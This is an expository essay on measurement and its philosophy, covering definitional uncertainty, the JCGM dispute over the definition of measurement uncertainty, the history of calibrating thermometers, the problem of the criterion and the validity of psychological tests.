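If the ends of a table are not quite straight, its length depends on where across its width someone measures. It might be anything from 1,800.1 to 1,800.5 mm, and a carpenter asked for "the length of the table" could defend any figure in that range. The spread of 0.4 mm is the definitional uncertainty. No ruler can reduce it, because "the length of the table" doesn't specify where to measure.

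If every figure in the range is equally defensible, the spread has a standard deviation of 0.4/√12, or about 0.12 mm. Combining it with the uncertainty of the instrument gives:

| Instrument | Instrument's standard uncertainty (mm) | Combined standard uncertainty (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Tape measure | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| Good steel rule | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Laser | 0.01 | 0.12 |

With a tape measure, the uneven ends hardly matter. But replacing the steel rule with a laser ten times as good only reduces the combined uncertainty from 0.15 to 0.12 mm, and even a perfect instrument would not reduce it further.

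To improve on this, the carpenter has to specify which length to measure. Willink gives a similar example, a rod with one rough end. Suppose the carpenter uses the laser at 16 randomly chosen places across the table and averages the results. As an estimate of the table's mean length, the average has a standard uncertainty of 0.12/√16, or 0.03 mm. As an estimate of the length at a place a customer chooses later, the same average has an uncertainty of about 0.12 mm, and further readings will hardly reduce it. A customer who wants to fit the table into an alcove 1,800.4 mm wide needs to know its greatest length. The table won't fit, even though its average length is about 1,800.3 mm.

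The GUM recognises definitional uncertainty but assumes it is small enough to ignore, so that a measurand has an "essentially unique" value. That is reasonable for the table and the tape measure, but less reasonable for core temperature, because a good thermometer can detect the differences between sites in the body. Mari and colleagues think most quantities people measure in daily life have some definitional uncertainty.

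### Teller's objection

Teller argues in *Measurement Accuracy Realism* that nobody, including the carpenter, can remove definitional uncertainty altogether by adding more detail to the definition. One of his examples, taken from the GUM, is the speed of sound in dry air with a stated composition, at a temperature of 273.15 kelvins and a pressure of 101,325 pascals. Teller thinks that the temperature most plausibly means 273.15 kelvins give or take 0.005. The speed of sound is proportional to the square root of the absolute temperature, so this tolerance alone leaves a range of about 6 millimetres per second in a speed of about 331 metres per second. If the definition instead requires exactly 273.15 kelvins throughout, it doesn't describe any real air, because real air is always slightly warmer in some places than in others.

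Naming a particular body of air doesn't give a single speed of sound. Teller asks about the speed of sound in the Sydney Opera House at eight o'clock on a certain evening. Someone would have to specify whether the vestibule counts and whether the doors are open. Even then, the speed would vary with temperature across the auditorium, by about 0.6 metres per second per degree.

Teller concludes that "the speed of sound in the Opera House" does not refer to any one number, because nothing about how people use the phrase, or the circumstances in which they use it, picks one out. He leaves open whether nature contains exact quantities.

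The phrase could refer to the interval of all speeds that fit the description only if that interval had exact ends, but nothing settles whether the tolerance on the temperature is 0.005 or 0.004 degrees. The description also leaves open whether the speed is that of a single wave crest or of a whole pulse of sound, which can differ. Units raise a similar difficulty, because metrologists define the second by the radiation from a caesium atom at rest and at absolute zero, and no real atom is in that state. Teller thinks the interval proposal fails completely for a general quantity such as mass. Newtonian mechanics, relativity and quantum field theory each treat mass differently, and because nobody knows how a later theory will treat it, nobody can list the more exact definitions that the interval should cover.

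He proposes keeping the true value as an idealisation, much as a carpenter treats a tabletop as flat. Following Tal, he holds that this is safe when different ways of measuring a quantity agree within their stated uncertainties, provided those uncertainties come from good models of each method.

Teller's argument works well against a true value with endless decimal places, but much less well against the ordinary idea of error. The definition of "the temperature of the water bath" may fix that temperature only to within a few thousandths of a degree, while thermometer A is off by 0.7 degrees. The thermometer's error is about 0.7 degrees whichever acceptable temperature we pick. An error lacks a clear size only when it is about as small as the imprecision in the definition.

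### Keeping both error and uncertainty

Mari and Giordani, in *Modeling measurement*, argue that metrologists need both concepts because they apply to different things. Their example is calculating the area of a sheet of paper by treating it as a perfect rectangle and multiplying the two sides. The rectangle is a model with an exact area, so a stated area can be true or false of it. The sheet is only roughly rectangular, so uncertainty has to cover the mismatch as well as any error in measuring the sides.

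Suppose the sheet is 297 mm long, 210.0 mm wide at one end and 210.4 mm wide at the other. Multiplying the length by the width at the narrow end gives an area of 62,370 square millimetres. If the long sides are straight, the real area is about 59 square millimetres larger, even if both measurements were free of error. An analysis of ruler-reading errors alone would leave out this difference. On Mari and Giordani's account, the causes of uncertainty include loose definitions and simplified models as well as measurement errors.

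Mari and Giordani also find a contradiction in the GUM. Its drafters called the word "true" unnecessary because a true value is simply the value. If the value of the measurand is also the best estimate of it, then it is known, but the drafters had dropped true values because they were unknowable. Mari and Giordani avoid the contradiction by separating the model (a rectangle) from the object (the sheet it represents). But their account still needs someone to judge how closely the rectangle resembles the sheet, and the natural way to judge that is to take more measurements.

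### The dispute over the official definition

This disagreement has delayed a change to the field's official vocabulary. The newer definition of uncertainty, as remaining doubt about the true value, appeared in JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023). Possolo (2025), in *Measurement uncertainty redefined*, traces the wording to a guide he wrote in 2015 for NIST, which adopted it. The proposal for the vocabulary's fourth edition became "doubt about the value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement". JCGM explained in a note that it had left out "true" as redundant, so the omission was hardly a concession to people who reject true values.

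JCGM presented the proposal in a webinar on 2 July 2025 and asked the audience two questions. According to the minutes in JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), about 900 people attended and about 450 answered. Two thirds were in favour of the new definition, but half also said that they needed more justification in order to form an opinion. The minutes suggest that the questions may have confused some people. If "half" means half of everyone who answered, at least 75 people supported the definition while saying that they couldn't yet judge it. The number who supported it without wanting more justification could then be anything from 75 to 225. The chair had also made clear that this was not a formal vote. (BIPM's *Webinar explores future definition of 'measurement uncertainty'* (2025) gives a total of more than 2,000 participants across three platforms, so the 450 may have been a small part of the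 audience.)

Before the webinar, JCGM had announced that its two working groups, one for the guide and one for the vocabulary, agreed on the definition. The minutes record that they had been unable to agree. Some members of the vocabulary group felt that the webinar had not presented all sides fairly, and they set out their case in the paper by Mari and colleagues that December. It makes three objections:

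- Doubt is a psychological state, whereas metrologists work with mathematical quantities. Mari and colleagues ask whether anyone would want to write an uncertainty budget as a list of doubts.
- The new definition is about a true value, which is generally unknown, whereas the old one is about values that people assign and therefore know.
- "The" value implies that there is only one, so the definition doesn't cover measurands with definitional uncertainty.

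The objection about psychology seems the weakest. The GUM's own drafters wrote that the word "uncertainty" means doubt, and JCGM's proposed notes explain that a probability distribution can describe the doubt in full. Willink's argument counts against the objection about true values, since a probability distribution has to be a distribution over possible values of something. Mari and colleagues would rather leave open what that something is. They think their generalised version of the old definition has the advantage that people with different views of truth could all accept it.

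The table supports the objection about uniqueness. Bich, who presented the case for the new definition at the webinar, answered it with a clause from the GUM, under which the measurands are the quantities that describe the distribution if only a distribution of values can represent a phenomenon. For the table, these might be the mean length and the spread. This works for a carpenter who has time to measure both, but people must first replace their question with a more exact one to state any uncertainty.

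In January 2026 JCGM kept the old definition in the third draft of the vocabulary and sent the draft to its member organisations for a six-month vote. Members of ISO and its electrotechnical counterpart, IEC, had until 14 July 2026 to vote. BIPM's *Session I of the 115th meeting*, the minutes of a later committee meeting, confirms that the new definition had not won wide agreement. JCGM will hold any substantive technical comments for a future edition, so the vote can accept or reject the draft but is unlikely to change its definition. The draft, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), accommodates both views by defining terms such as error and accuracy by comparison with a reference value, which may or may not be a true value.

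### What the choice of view changes

Neither the old definition nor the new one would have revealed thermometer A's offset. Bich told the webinar that the new one would have "no impact whatsoever" on most laboratories' practice, because they would go on reporting the same standard deviations and intervals. If so, the new definition would do little harm, but, as Mari and colleagues point out, the old one can't be causing much trouble either.

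The choice of statistical method can matter more. In classical statistics, the average of thermometer B's five readings has a standard uncertainty of 0.24 degrees. A Bayesian who starts with no information about the temperature or the noise would get 0.34 from the same readings, because five readings leave a lot of doubt about how noisy the thermometer is. Yet both methods give the same 95% interval, about 0.66 degrees either side of the average, though the 95% means something different in each.

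Definitional uncertainty matters when deciding where to spend money. A buyer who insists on knowing the table's length to within 0.05 mm should first specify where to measure it, which costs nothing, before paying for a laser. The wording of the definition of uncertainty also matters for classifications. An insect's species has no spread of values around an average, so the old definition doesn't fit it, but it's easy to be unsure which species an insect is. Bich counts this as an advantage of the new wording. The draft vocabulary uses a separate term for uncertainty about classifications, "examination uncertainty".

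### Does an objective have a true value?

The hospital that rewarded its wards for low temperature readings had a true objective, that patients recover. "Recover" is at least as loose as "length". It could mean surviving for a month, staying out of hospital for a month or returning to normal life within three months. Suppose the hospital compares three policies, with these invented results for every 100 patients:

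| Policy | Last reading below 38 °C | Alive after a month | Not readmitted within a month | Back to normal life in three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer treatment | 90 | 97 | 90 | 70 |
| Earlier discharge with home visits | 88 | 96 | 88 | 76 |
| Paracetamol before the last reading | 99 | 94 | 83 | 65 |

The hospital can't say whether longer treatment or earlier discharge serves its objective better until it decides what it means by recovery. But it can already see that paracetamol is the worst of the three, because it comes last on every version of the objective, even though it comes first on the temperature reading. A proxy has favoured the wrong option if some other option is better on every acceptable version of the objective, whether or not it is the same one each time. This holds even if there is no single true objective, just as thermometer A is wrong whichever acceptable value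 we take for the temperature of the bath.

The criticism is no longer convincing where the versions disagree. The temperature reading ranks longer treatment slightly above earlier discharge. We can't call that ranking a mistake, because the hospital's objective doesn't settle which is better, but it reflects a choice the hospital had not made.

A group's objective can also be indefinite because its members want different things, even when each of them has a definite aim. The carpenter can settle which length of the table matters by asking the customer. In a hospital, a patient may want to go home while a manager wants fewer readmissions, and a more precise definition of recovery would favor one of them without resolving the conflict.

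The table's uneven ends hardly mattered until the carpenter had a precise instrument. Vagueness in an objective may also be harmless while people choose among a few familiar options, but start to matter when someone searches more widely. The search can turn up policies that nobody had in mind when they agreed that patients should recover, and the different meanings of "recover" may rank those policies very differently.

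## How can an instrument be checked without already knowing the answer?

The technician could detect thermometer A's offset because a far better instrument had provided the temperature of the water bath. Someone had checked that instrument against an even better one, and so on back to a time when nobody had a good thermometer for comparison.

Makers of early thermometers sealed a liquid in a glass tube, marked its level in freezing water as 0 and in boiling water as 100, and divided the space between into a hundred equal parts. The mark at 50 means halfway in temperature only if the liquid expands by the same amount for every degree. Thermometers filled with different liquids agree at the two ends, because their makers forced them to, but not in between:

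| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

At most one of the three liquids can be right between the ends. The obvious way to find out which is to heat each liquid and plot its volume against its temperature. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on a 2004 book by the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang, explains in four steps why this can't work:

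1. We want to know the temperature.
2. Nobody can observe temperature directly, so we infer it from something we can observe, such as the height of a column of mercury.
3. The inference needs a law that gives the temperature for each height.
4. To test the law, we would have to compare heights with temperatures, and we have no temperatures until we have the law.

Chang calls this the problem of *nomic measurement* ("nomic" means "concerning a law"). The philosopher Bas van Fraassen calls it the problem of *coordination*, because it requires connecting a term in a theory with something people can do in a laboratory.

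### Mixing water

In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to produce known temperatures without relying on a thermometer. He reasoned that a mixture of equal amounts of freezing and boiling water must be halfway between them in temperature. On his scale water boiled at 80, so the mixture should have been at 40. A mercury thermometer read 38.6, one filled with olive oil 37.8, one with alcohol 33.7 and one with water 19.2. Because mercury came closest, De Luc concluded that nature had given it to us for making thermometers.

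De Luc's calculation assumes that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming. Testing this assumption requires a thermometer, so his reasoning was still circular. The theories of the time couldn't settle the matter either. Many physicists thought heat was a substance, caloric, but they disagreed about how it behaved. John Dalton's version implied that mixtures end up hotter than De Luc had calculated, while René-Just Haüy's implied that they end up cooler. If Haüy was right, mercury's reading of 38.6 might have been correct.

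In 1821, Pierre-Simon Laplace used caloric theory to argue that a gas expands evenly with temperature, which would make air better than mercury for thermometers. His argument relied on assumptions about the forces between particles of caloric, which nobody could observe and which turned out not to exist.

### Laying down a rule

Another response is to choose a fluid as the standard rather than look for the right one. Ernst Mach argued in 1896 that there is no fact about which fluid expands most evenly, because "equal differences of temperature" has no definite meaning until somebody picks a standard. On this view, called *conventionalism*, people can define equal differences of temperature as those that produce equal expansions of air. "Air expands evenly" is then true by definition, so no experiment could refute it.

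Hans Reichenbach applied the same idea to length. We assume that a measuring rod stays the same length when someone carries it across a room. But if some force stretched everything on the far side of the room by 1%, including the rod and the person carrying it, nobody could detect the change. Reichenbach therefore held that "the rod keeps its length" is a rule for using the word "length", and is neither true nor false.

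Conventionalism avoids the circularity, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it makes the choice of standard look arbitrary and fixed. In practice, scientists choose standards partly on evidence and replace them with ones they consider more accurate. If air thermometers were a better standard than alcohol ones only by convention, it would be hard to explain what scientists think they are improving.

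### Bridgman's many temperatures

The Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman faced this problem when he produced pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone before him and the existing gauges broke down. He had to devise a new measure for each new range, with no established gauge to check it against.

In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), Bridgman wrote that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". On this view, later called *operationalism*, length measured with a ruler and the distance to the moon calculated from the travel time of light are, strictly speaking, two concepts. Bridgman allowed people to use one name for both as long as the two procedures agree wherever both are possible, but he regarded this as a practical convenience. Operationalism removes the circularity in checking thermometers because it treats mercury temperature and alcohol temperature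 as separate concepts, each defined by what its own thermometer shows, so neither needs a law to connect it with anything further.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) describes the problems with defining a quantity by the procedure used to measure it. The procedure can't fail to measure what it defines, so it makes no sense to ask whether it is valid. If thermometer A read 38.2 °C in a bath at 37.5 °C, that would be a correct measurement of thermometer-A temperature. Carl Hempel objected that concepts would multiply without end, when scientists want a few concepts that connect many phenomena. Bridgman conceded in 1938 that, out of context, his slogan was "obviously going too far".

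His warning about extending a scale is still sound. A thermometer's maker can easily add marks up to 350 °C, but tests between 0 and 100 °C don't establish that the thermometer is reliable at that temperature.

### Regnault's comparisons

In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without knowing the true temperatures or relying on a theory of heat. If a type of thermometer is to give true temperatures, all thermometers of that type must at least agree with one another, which Chang calls *comparability*. This requirement rests on the assumption that a thing can't have two temperatures at once, which Chang calls the *principle of single value*.

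Regnault compared mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass. These are some of his readings in °C, next to those of an air thermometer:

| Air | Mercury in crystal glass | Mercury in ordinary glass |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 200 | 201.25 | 199.70 |
| 300 | 305.72 | 301.08 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 |

The glass in a thermometer also expands when heated, and different kinds of glass expand by different amounts. At the highest temperature tested, two mercury thermometers made with different glass were 6.5 degrees apart, so at least one was wrong, whatever the true temperature was. An operationalist, who defines temperature by the procedure used to measure it, would need a separate concept of temperature for each kind of glass.

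Air thermometers did much better. Regnault filled two thermometers with air at different densities and compared them up to about 340 °C, and their readings never differed by more than 0.29 degrees. He concluded that the air thermometer was the only one to use with confidence above 100 °C.

This showed that air thermometers were consistent, but it didn't show that air expands evenly. Suppose someone relabelled every thermometer by the rule

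new reading = t + t(t − 100)/1000

where t is the old reading. The rule leaves 0 and 100 where they are but turns 50 into 47.5 and 350 into 437.5. Regnault's two air thermometers would still agree to within half a degree, and the two mercury ones would now be more than ten degrees apart. Air would pass the test and mercury would fail it, just as before, although the old and new scales can't both have equal steps. As Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* puts the result, air "behaved more consistently than its rivals".

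Comparability might also not have settled which type of thermometer to use. Every type could have failed the test, or several could have passed while disagreeing with one another. Regnault saw a hint of the second problem when he compared an air thermometer with one filled with a sulphurous gas. They differed by nearly three degrees at about 320 °C, so two gas thermometers would not necessarily agree.

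### Correcting a standard with its own help

Regnault's air thermometer contained mercury thermometers, which he had discredited. Some of the air sat in thin tubes outside the heated bulb, and he relied on the mercury thermometers to measure its temperature and correct the reading.

Chang thinks Regnault was entitled to use mercury thermometers to correct for the air in the tubes. The tubes held little air and stayed at low temperatures, where mercury and air thermometers agree well. If the tubes had, say, a hundredth of the bulb's volume, misjudging their temperature by half a degree would change a reading near 330 °C by only about 0.02 degrees. In any case, Regnault was testing whether the final readings agreed, and a bad correction would have been more likely to spoil the agreement than to create it.

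Chang sees this as typical of how standards improve. People start from a standard they have some reason to trust, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. He calls each round an *epistemic iteration*. The first standard for temperature was the sense of hot and cold. It agreed well enough with simple devices in which a liquid rises when warmed to give people a reason to trust the devices. But lukewarm water feels warm to someone coming in from the snow and cool to someone getting out of a hot bath, while the liquid in the device stands at the same level for both. People came to trust the device over their own sense of hot and cold.

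Later physicists were able to test assumptions that De Luc and Regnault had to leave untested. From 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, developed a definition of temperature that doesn't depend on any particular fluid and is based instead on the work that an ideal heat engine can do. Physicists could then measure how far real air departs from even expansion. They could also test De Luc's assumption that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming. It was nearly right, since the amount varies by only about 1% between 0 and 100 °C.

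Van Fraassen makes a similar point about the original circle. The questions "What is temperature?" and "What counts as measuring it?" cannot be answered separately, but people can improve both answers together. The circle seems hopeless only to someone who demands a starting point free of assumptions.

### Why agreement counts, and when it doesn't

All this relies on agreement between instruments, and that reliance needs some justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of why we should take agreement among inaccurate measurements as a sign of truth at all.

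Agreement between two instruments is evidence that both work, because independent mistakes rarely coincide. Suppose each of two thermometers has a 90% chance of working. If both work, they show the same number, and a broken one shows any of fifty numbers at random. The chance that both work is 81% before anyone reads them and rises to 99.5% if they agree, because a broken thermometer would match the other only one time in fifty.

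Now suppose the same laboratory calibrated both thermometers, and there is a 5% chance that its reference was wrong. Two thermometers agree just as often when their shared reference is wrong as when it is right, so their agreement doesn't change the 5% chance. Agreement among a hundred more thermometers from the same laboratory wouldn't change it either.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a case from Allan Franklin and colleagues in which a second instrument does help. Someone testing whether objects expand when heated needs to measure their temperatures. A mercury thermometer works only if mercury expands when heated, so using one seems to assume the hypothesis under test. The experimenter can avoid that assumption by calibrating the mercury thermometer against a constant-volume gas thermometer, which relies on a law about the pressure of the gas rather than on its expansion.

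This answers that worry, but two instruments that work on different principles can still share a bias. At an altitude of about 1,500 metres, water boils at roughly 95 °C. If the owner of a workshop there marks the boiling point as 100 on both the mercury and the gas thermometer, the two will agree closely, but both will read about five degrees too high near the boiling point. Comparing them with each other would not reveal the error, but taking either one down to the coast would, because it would read about 105 in boiling water there.

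It also matters whether people adjusted their instruments until the results agreed. Thomas Kuhn pointed out that Dalton's law that elements combine in whole-number proportions at first conflicted with some of the best measurements. Chemists improved their techniques by assuming the law was right. That was reasonable, since a good theory can show where an apparatus is going wrong, but the resulting agreement was weaker evidence for the law than if they had reached it without assuming the law.

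Agreement between instruments can be evidence that they are right, even when each is doubtful on its own. In the eighteenth century, the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank in them. Critics thought his temperatures were much too high and preferred other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool or measuring the expansion of air. Each of these relied on a law that nobody had tested at such temperatures. According to NYU, Chang concludes that each rival standard was as poorly established as Wedgwood's and that their main strength was their agreement with one another. This agreement matters because there is no obvious reason why a mistake about cooling should produce the same wrong temperature as a mistake about how air expands.

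### The problem of the criterion

The circle is not peculiar to measurement. Ancient sceptics argued that to tell true beliefs from false ones we need a standard, or criterion, and that to know whether a standard is any good we must already know which beliefs are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* states this *problem of the criterion* as two claims about any source of belief, such as eyesight, memory or a thermometer:

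- We can know that a belief from the source is true only if we first know that the source is reliable.
- We can know that the source is reliable only if we first know that some beliefs from it are true.

We can check one source against another, but the second source needs checking too. Since we have a limited number of sources, we eventually come back to one we have already used.

Many philosophers reject the first claim and hold that a reliable source can give us knowledge before anyone has shown that it is reliable. Jonathan Vogel's story of Roxanne illustrates the problem with this view. Roxanne believes whatever her car's fuel gauge shows, and the gauge happens to be reliable. Each time she looks at it, she notes the reading and the amount of fuel in the tank, which she takes from that same reading. The two always match, so she concludes that the gauge is reliable. She seems to have learned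 nothing, although each of her steps was reliable.

*Coherentists* hold that beliefs justify one another by fitting together, without any of them having to be justified first. James Van Cleve objects that this would also justify Roxanne's beliefs about the gauge and the tank, because they fit together perfectly.

Roxanne's check could not have failed, because she knew the tank only through the gauge, so even a broken gauge would have matched. Mercury thermometers, however, failed Regnault's check, and the thermometers from the mountain workshop would similarly fail at the coast. This suggests that an instrument can be part of its own test as long as the result could have gone against it. In *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, Barnett (2013) defends a qualified version of a related view, that there is nothing especially wrong with using a questionable source to assess its own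 reliability. On this view, asking a questionable witness whether she is honest may be no worse than asking her about anything else.

### Worley's thesis and its critics

*The Problem of the Criterion* (Worley, 2021), an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the regress with a measurement. You say a sandwich is three inches tall because you used a ruler, but how do you know the ruler is accurate, or that you can trust your eyes to read it? Worley thinks the problem has no solution. We can take certain facts on faith, take a method on faith or give up on knowledge, but each choice assumes something we can't justify.

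Worley (2026) argues in *Fundamental Uncertainty* that this circle makes our knowledge permanently uncertain, however good the evidence. We manage by making practical assumptions that help us reach our goals, so the truth we can know depends partly on what we care about.

Worley held an essay contest about the book, and several entrants disputed parts of its thesis. One of them, under the username TAG, objects in *Review of Fundamental Uncertainty* that uncertainty has other sources, including vague words and, as in quantum mechanics, the world itself. TAG adds that uncertainty is very unevenly spread, so we can be surer of a prediction than of the mechanism behind it.

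Measurement supports TAG. The 0.4 mm spread in the uneven table's length comes from a loose definition. Even if everyone agreed on which rulers to trust, that spread would remain and a resistor would still produce thermal noise. The circle can at most explain why some doubt remains about the instruments.

A commenter on the 2021 essay, abramdemski, argues that Worley treats several separate problems as one, including whether we can know anything with certainty and whether justifications can avoid being either circular or endless. People who think in probabilities lose nothing by accepting that we can't know anything with certainty. This fits the practice of metrologists, who stopped claiming certainty long ago and state an uncertainty instead.

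StanislavKrym's review, subtitled *Alternate Framework and Pointwise Reduction*, starts instead with an ideal reasoner who has unlimited computing power, updates probabilities perfectly, and receives signals from sensors that sometimes malfunction. Such a reasoner would end up nearly certain about most things. Real people fall short mainly because they can consider only a few hypotheses, and the truth may be one nobody has thought of. StanislavKrym mostly accepts that knowledge is uncertain and that we rely on practical assumptions, but rejects the conclusion that truth depends on what we care about.

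The remark about hypotheses fits the history of measurement, including the loose fibre in the neutrino experiment. But StanislavKrym assumes that the sensors malfunction independently, which leaves out shared bias. If one person is sure that the available thermometers have no offset and another is sure that they all read 0.7 degrees too high, a million more readings from these thermometers won't make them agree, however well they reason. They need a thermometer without that offset or independent evidence of the offset's size, so the example supports Worley on this point.

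In *The Uncertainty That Matters Isn't Fundamental*, which won the contest's top prize, Jimmy applies the thesis to itself, arguing that if we might be wrong about our standards, we might also be wrong about which uncertainties are permanent, so we are never entitled to stop looking. Worley replied that fundamental uncertainty rarely decides anything in practice and is dangerous if it stops thought. In *Winners of the Fundamental Uncertainty Essay Contest*, Worley describes Jimmy's essay as another way of understanding the book's ideas.

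### What thermometers can settle

The history of thermometers supports the first part of Worley's thesis. De Luc needed an assumption about water, and Regnault, who tried to assume as little as possible, still needed the principle that a thing has only one temperature at a time. No experiment could have established that principle first, because a scientist who got two different readings for one object at the same time would conclude that a thermometer was wrong.

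It supports the second part less well. De Luc's assumption about water was a practical one that he couldn't justify in 1772, but later physicists tested it and found how far off it was. Scientists must always assume something, but that doesn't put any particular assumption beyond testing. The remaining doubt can also become very small. At 350 °C, Regnault could replace thermometers that disagreed by 6.5 degrees with ones that disagreed by a few tenths.

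Worley's claim that truth depends on what we care about gets little support. People's interests led them to measure the heat of kilns and determined how accurately they did it, but Regnault's interests could not make two kinds of glass expand by the same amount. The choice of scale comes closest to supporting the claim, because choosing one that makes the laws of physics simple is partly a matter of convenience, but people still can't choose what a thermometer reads on that scale.

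Coherence among instruments can give us good reason to trust them without first knowing the true values, provided that they differ in ways that matter and could have disagreed. It doesn't prove that the whole network of instruments and theories isn't wrong together. Nobody could detect Reichenbach's stretching force, an extreme case of such an error, but it would also never cause a practical problem such as a shelf too long for its alcove. An offset shared by every thermometer in a hospital is more worrying, because it can lead doctors to treat the wrong patients.

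## When does a score measure the thing it is named after?

People could check thermometers against one another, and they had a sense of hot and cold to start from. A school has less evidence that its reading test measures reading ability. Reading ability is a *construct*, an attribute that people measure with a test and don't observe directly. The indications are marks on paper, and anyone who calls their total a reading score is claiming that it depends on how well the pupil reads. The total may also depend on eyesight, patience or whether the pupil already knew the story in the passage.

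### Reliability and the limit it sets

A pupil who takes two equally hard versions of the test on successive days will rarely get the same mark on both. Psychologists write each mark as

score = t + e

where t is the average that the pupil would get over many versions and e is random error. The *reliability* of the test is the share of the variation in scores that is not random error. Suppose the variance of a year group's scores (the average squared distance from the mean) is 100, of which random error contributes 19. The reliability is then 81/100, or 0.81. The school can estimate it without knowing any pupil's t, because the correlation between two versions of the test equals the reliability if the versions are equally good and their errors are independent.

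Reliability limits how closely a score can follow any construct. Let c be reading ability itself. If random error has nothing to do with c, then

correlation(score, c) = correlation(t, c) × √reliability

In the example, random error raises the standard deviation from 9 for t to 10 for the scores. This error is unrelated to c, so the scores' correlation with c is 9/10 of t's. Since no correlation can exceed 1, a test with a reliability of 0.81 can correlate at most 0.9 with reading ability, or with anything else.

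A test reaches that limit only if t depends on reading ability alone. Like the average of many measurements from thermometer A, t includes any errors the repetitions share. If half of the variance in t came from something unrelated to reading, the correlation would be about 0.64. Doubling the length of the test would raise the reliability to about 0.90 and the limit to 0.95, but half of the variance in t would still be unrelated to reading.

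A perfectly reliable score can measure the wrong thing. Shoe size has a reliability close to 1, and in a school for children aged five to eleven it will correlate with reading ability, because older children have bigger feet and read better. Among children of the same age, the correlation should nearly vanish. A shoe-size test of reading would therefore be very consistent but worthless, because it lacks *validity*, the degree to which a score reflects the construct it is named after.

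### A network of predictions

If the school had a perfect measure of reading ability, it could check the test against that, but then it wouldn't need the test. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) said that when there is no such standard, researchers should set out what else ought to be true if the test measures the construct, and then find out whether it is. They called the system of laws that connects a construct with other constructs and with observations a *nomological network*.

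"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" gives the example of an imaginary test meant to measure proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam, but scores on a test of academic ambition might do the same. The imaginary test's scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the students are, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. They have almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which counts against the ambition theory. These results are evidence because, like Regnault's comparisons of thermometers, they could have come out differently.

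Validity is also a matter of degree. Suppose we define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the creativity test's reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory puzzle that takes some creativity to solve, perhaps 36% or more of that variance reflects creativity. The share that reflects creativity would then be between 36% and 84%, though Cronbach and Meehl call the lower figure tentative because the test and the puzzle may share something irrelevant. According to Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few psychologists have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to put numbers on validity, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

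People can come to trust a test over the judgements that first gave them a reason to trust it. Psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence test because its scores agreed with teachers' opinions. But in 1955, Cronbach and Meehl wrote that if three teachers call a child with an IQ of 135 stupid, psychologists should look for whatever misled the teachers or held back the child's schoolwork. They compare this with the way thermometers replaced the sense of touch. But thermometers also made other laws more regular, since samples of one material all melt at nearly the same reading. How far to trust the IQ score over the teachers depends on whether IQ scores have revealed similar regularities.

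### The effect of the method

A score depends on the method of measurement as well as the trait being measured. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treated reliability and validity as two ends of one scale. Reliability is agreement between measurements of the same trait by very similar methods, and validity (here, *convergent validity*) is agreement between measurements by very different methods. They also required *discriminant validity*, meaning that measures of different traits should not agree too well. Checking both kinds of validity takes at least two traits and two methods.

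In one of their examples, a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated their classmates on several traits and also took a word-association test of the same traits. The last column below follows from the fact that two fallible scores with reliabilities r₁ and r₂ can correlate at most √(r₁r₂).

| Trait | Ratings with word test, same trait | Ratings with ratings, highest for another trait | Most that reliability allows between ratings and word test |
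|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Honesty | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Poise | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| School drive | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.57 |

A child's courtesy rating predicted the same child's school drive rating much better than it predicted their courtesy score on the word test. Unreliability explains only part of this, because it would still have allowed correlations of about 0.5 between the two methods. The most likely explanation is a *halo effect*, in which children rate the classmates they like highly on everything. We can't tell from the table which method is more at fault, and the word test may have measured nothing useful. But the ratings of the four traits correlate so closely that they look more like one general impression than four measurements.

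Campbell and Fiske found that such results were typical. In one animal experiment, hunger and thirst correlated 0.87 when the experimenter measured both with an activity wheel, about as high as the correlation between repeated measurements of hunger. Statisticians have since built models that separate the effects of traits and methods, but *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* reports that these models often have computational problems and that researchers disagree on how to specify them.

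### Does the attribute cause the score?

Correlation seems to be the wrong basis for defining validity, since shoe size can correlate with reading ability without measuring it. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) instead proposes that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. By this definition, shoe size is not a valid measure of reading ability, because learning to read doesn't make feet grow.

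*The End of Construct Validity* argues that the older view has absurd consequences. Followers of Cronbach and Meehl usually treat validity as the strength of the evidence for interpreting a score in a certain way. Chemists once had good evidence for phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off, so the older view implies that their measures of it were valid until the theory was rejected. On the causal view, those measures were never valid, because there was no phlogiston to affect their results.

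A defender of construct validation can reply that the chemists had good reason to think their measures were valid but were mistaken, just as the owner of thermometer A had good reason to trust five agreeing readings. *A Defense and Definition of Construct Validity in Psychology* (Stone, 2022) separates the validity of a measure from the legitimacy of the construct, so one can also say that the problem was phlogiston itself.

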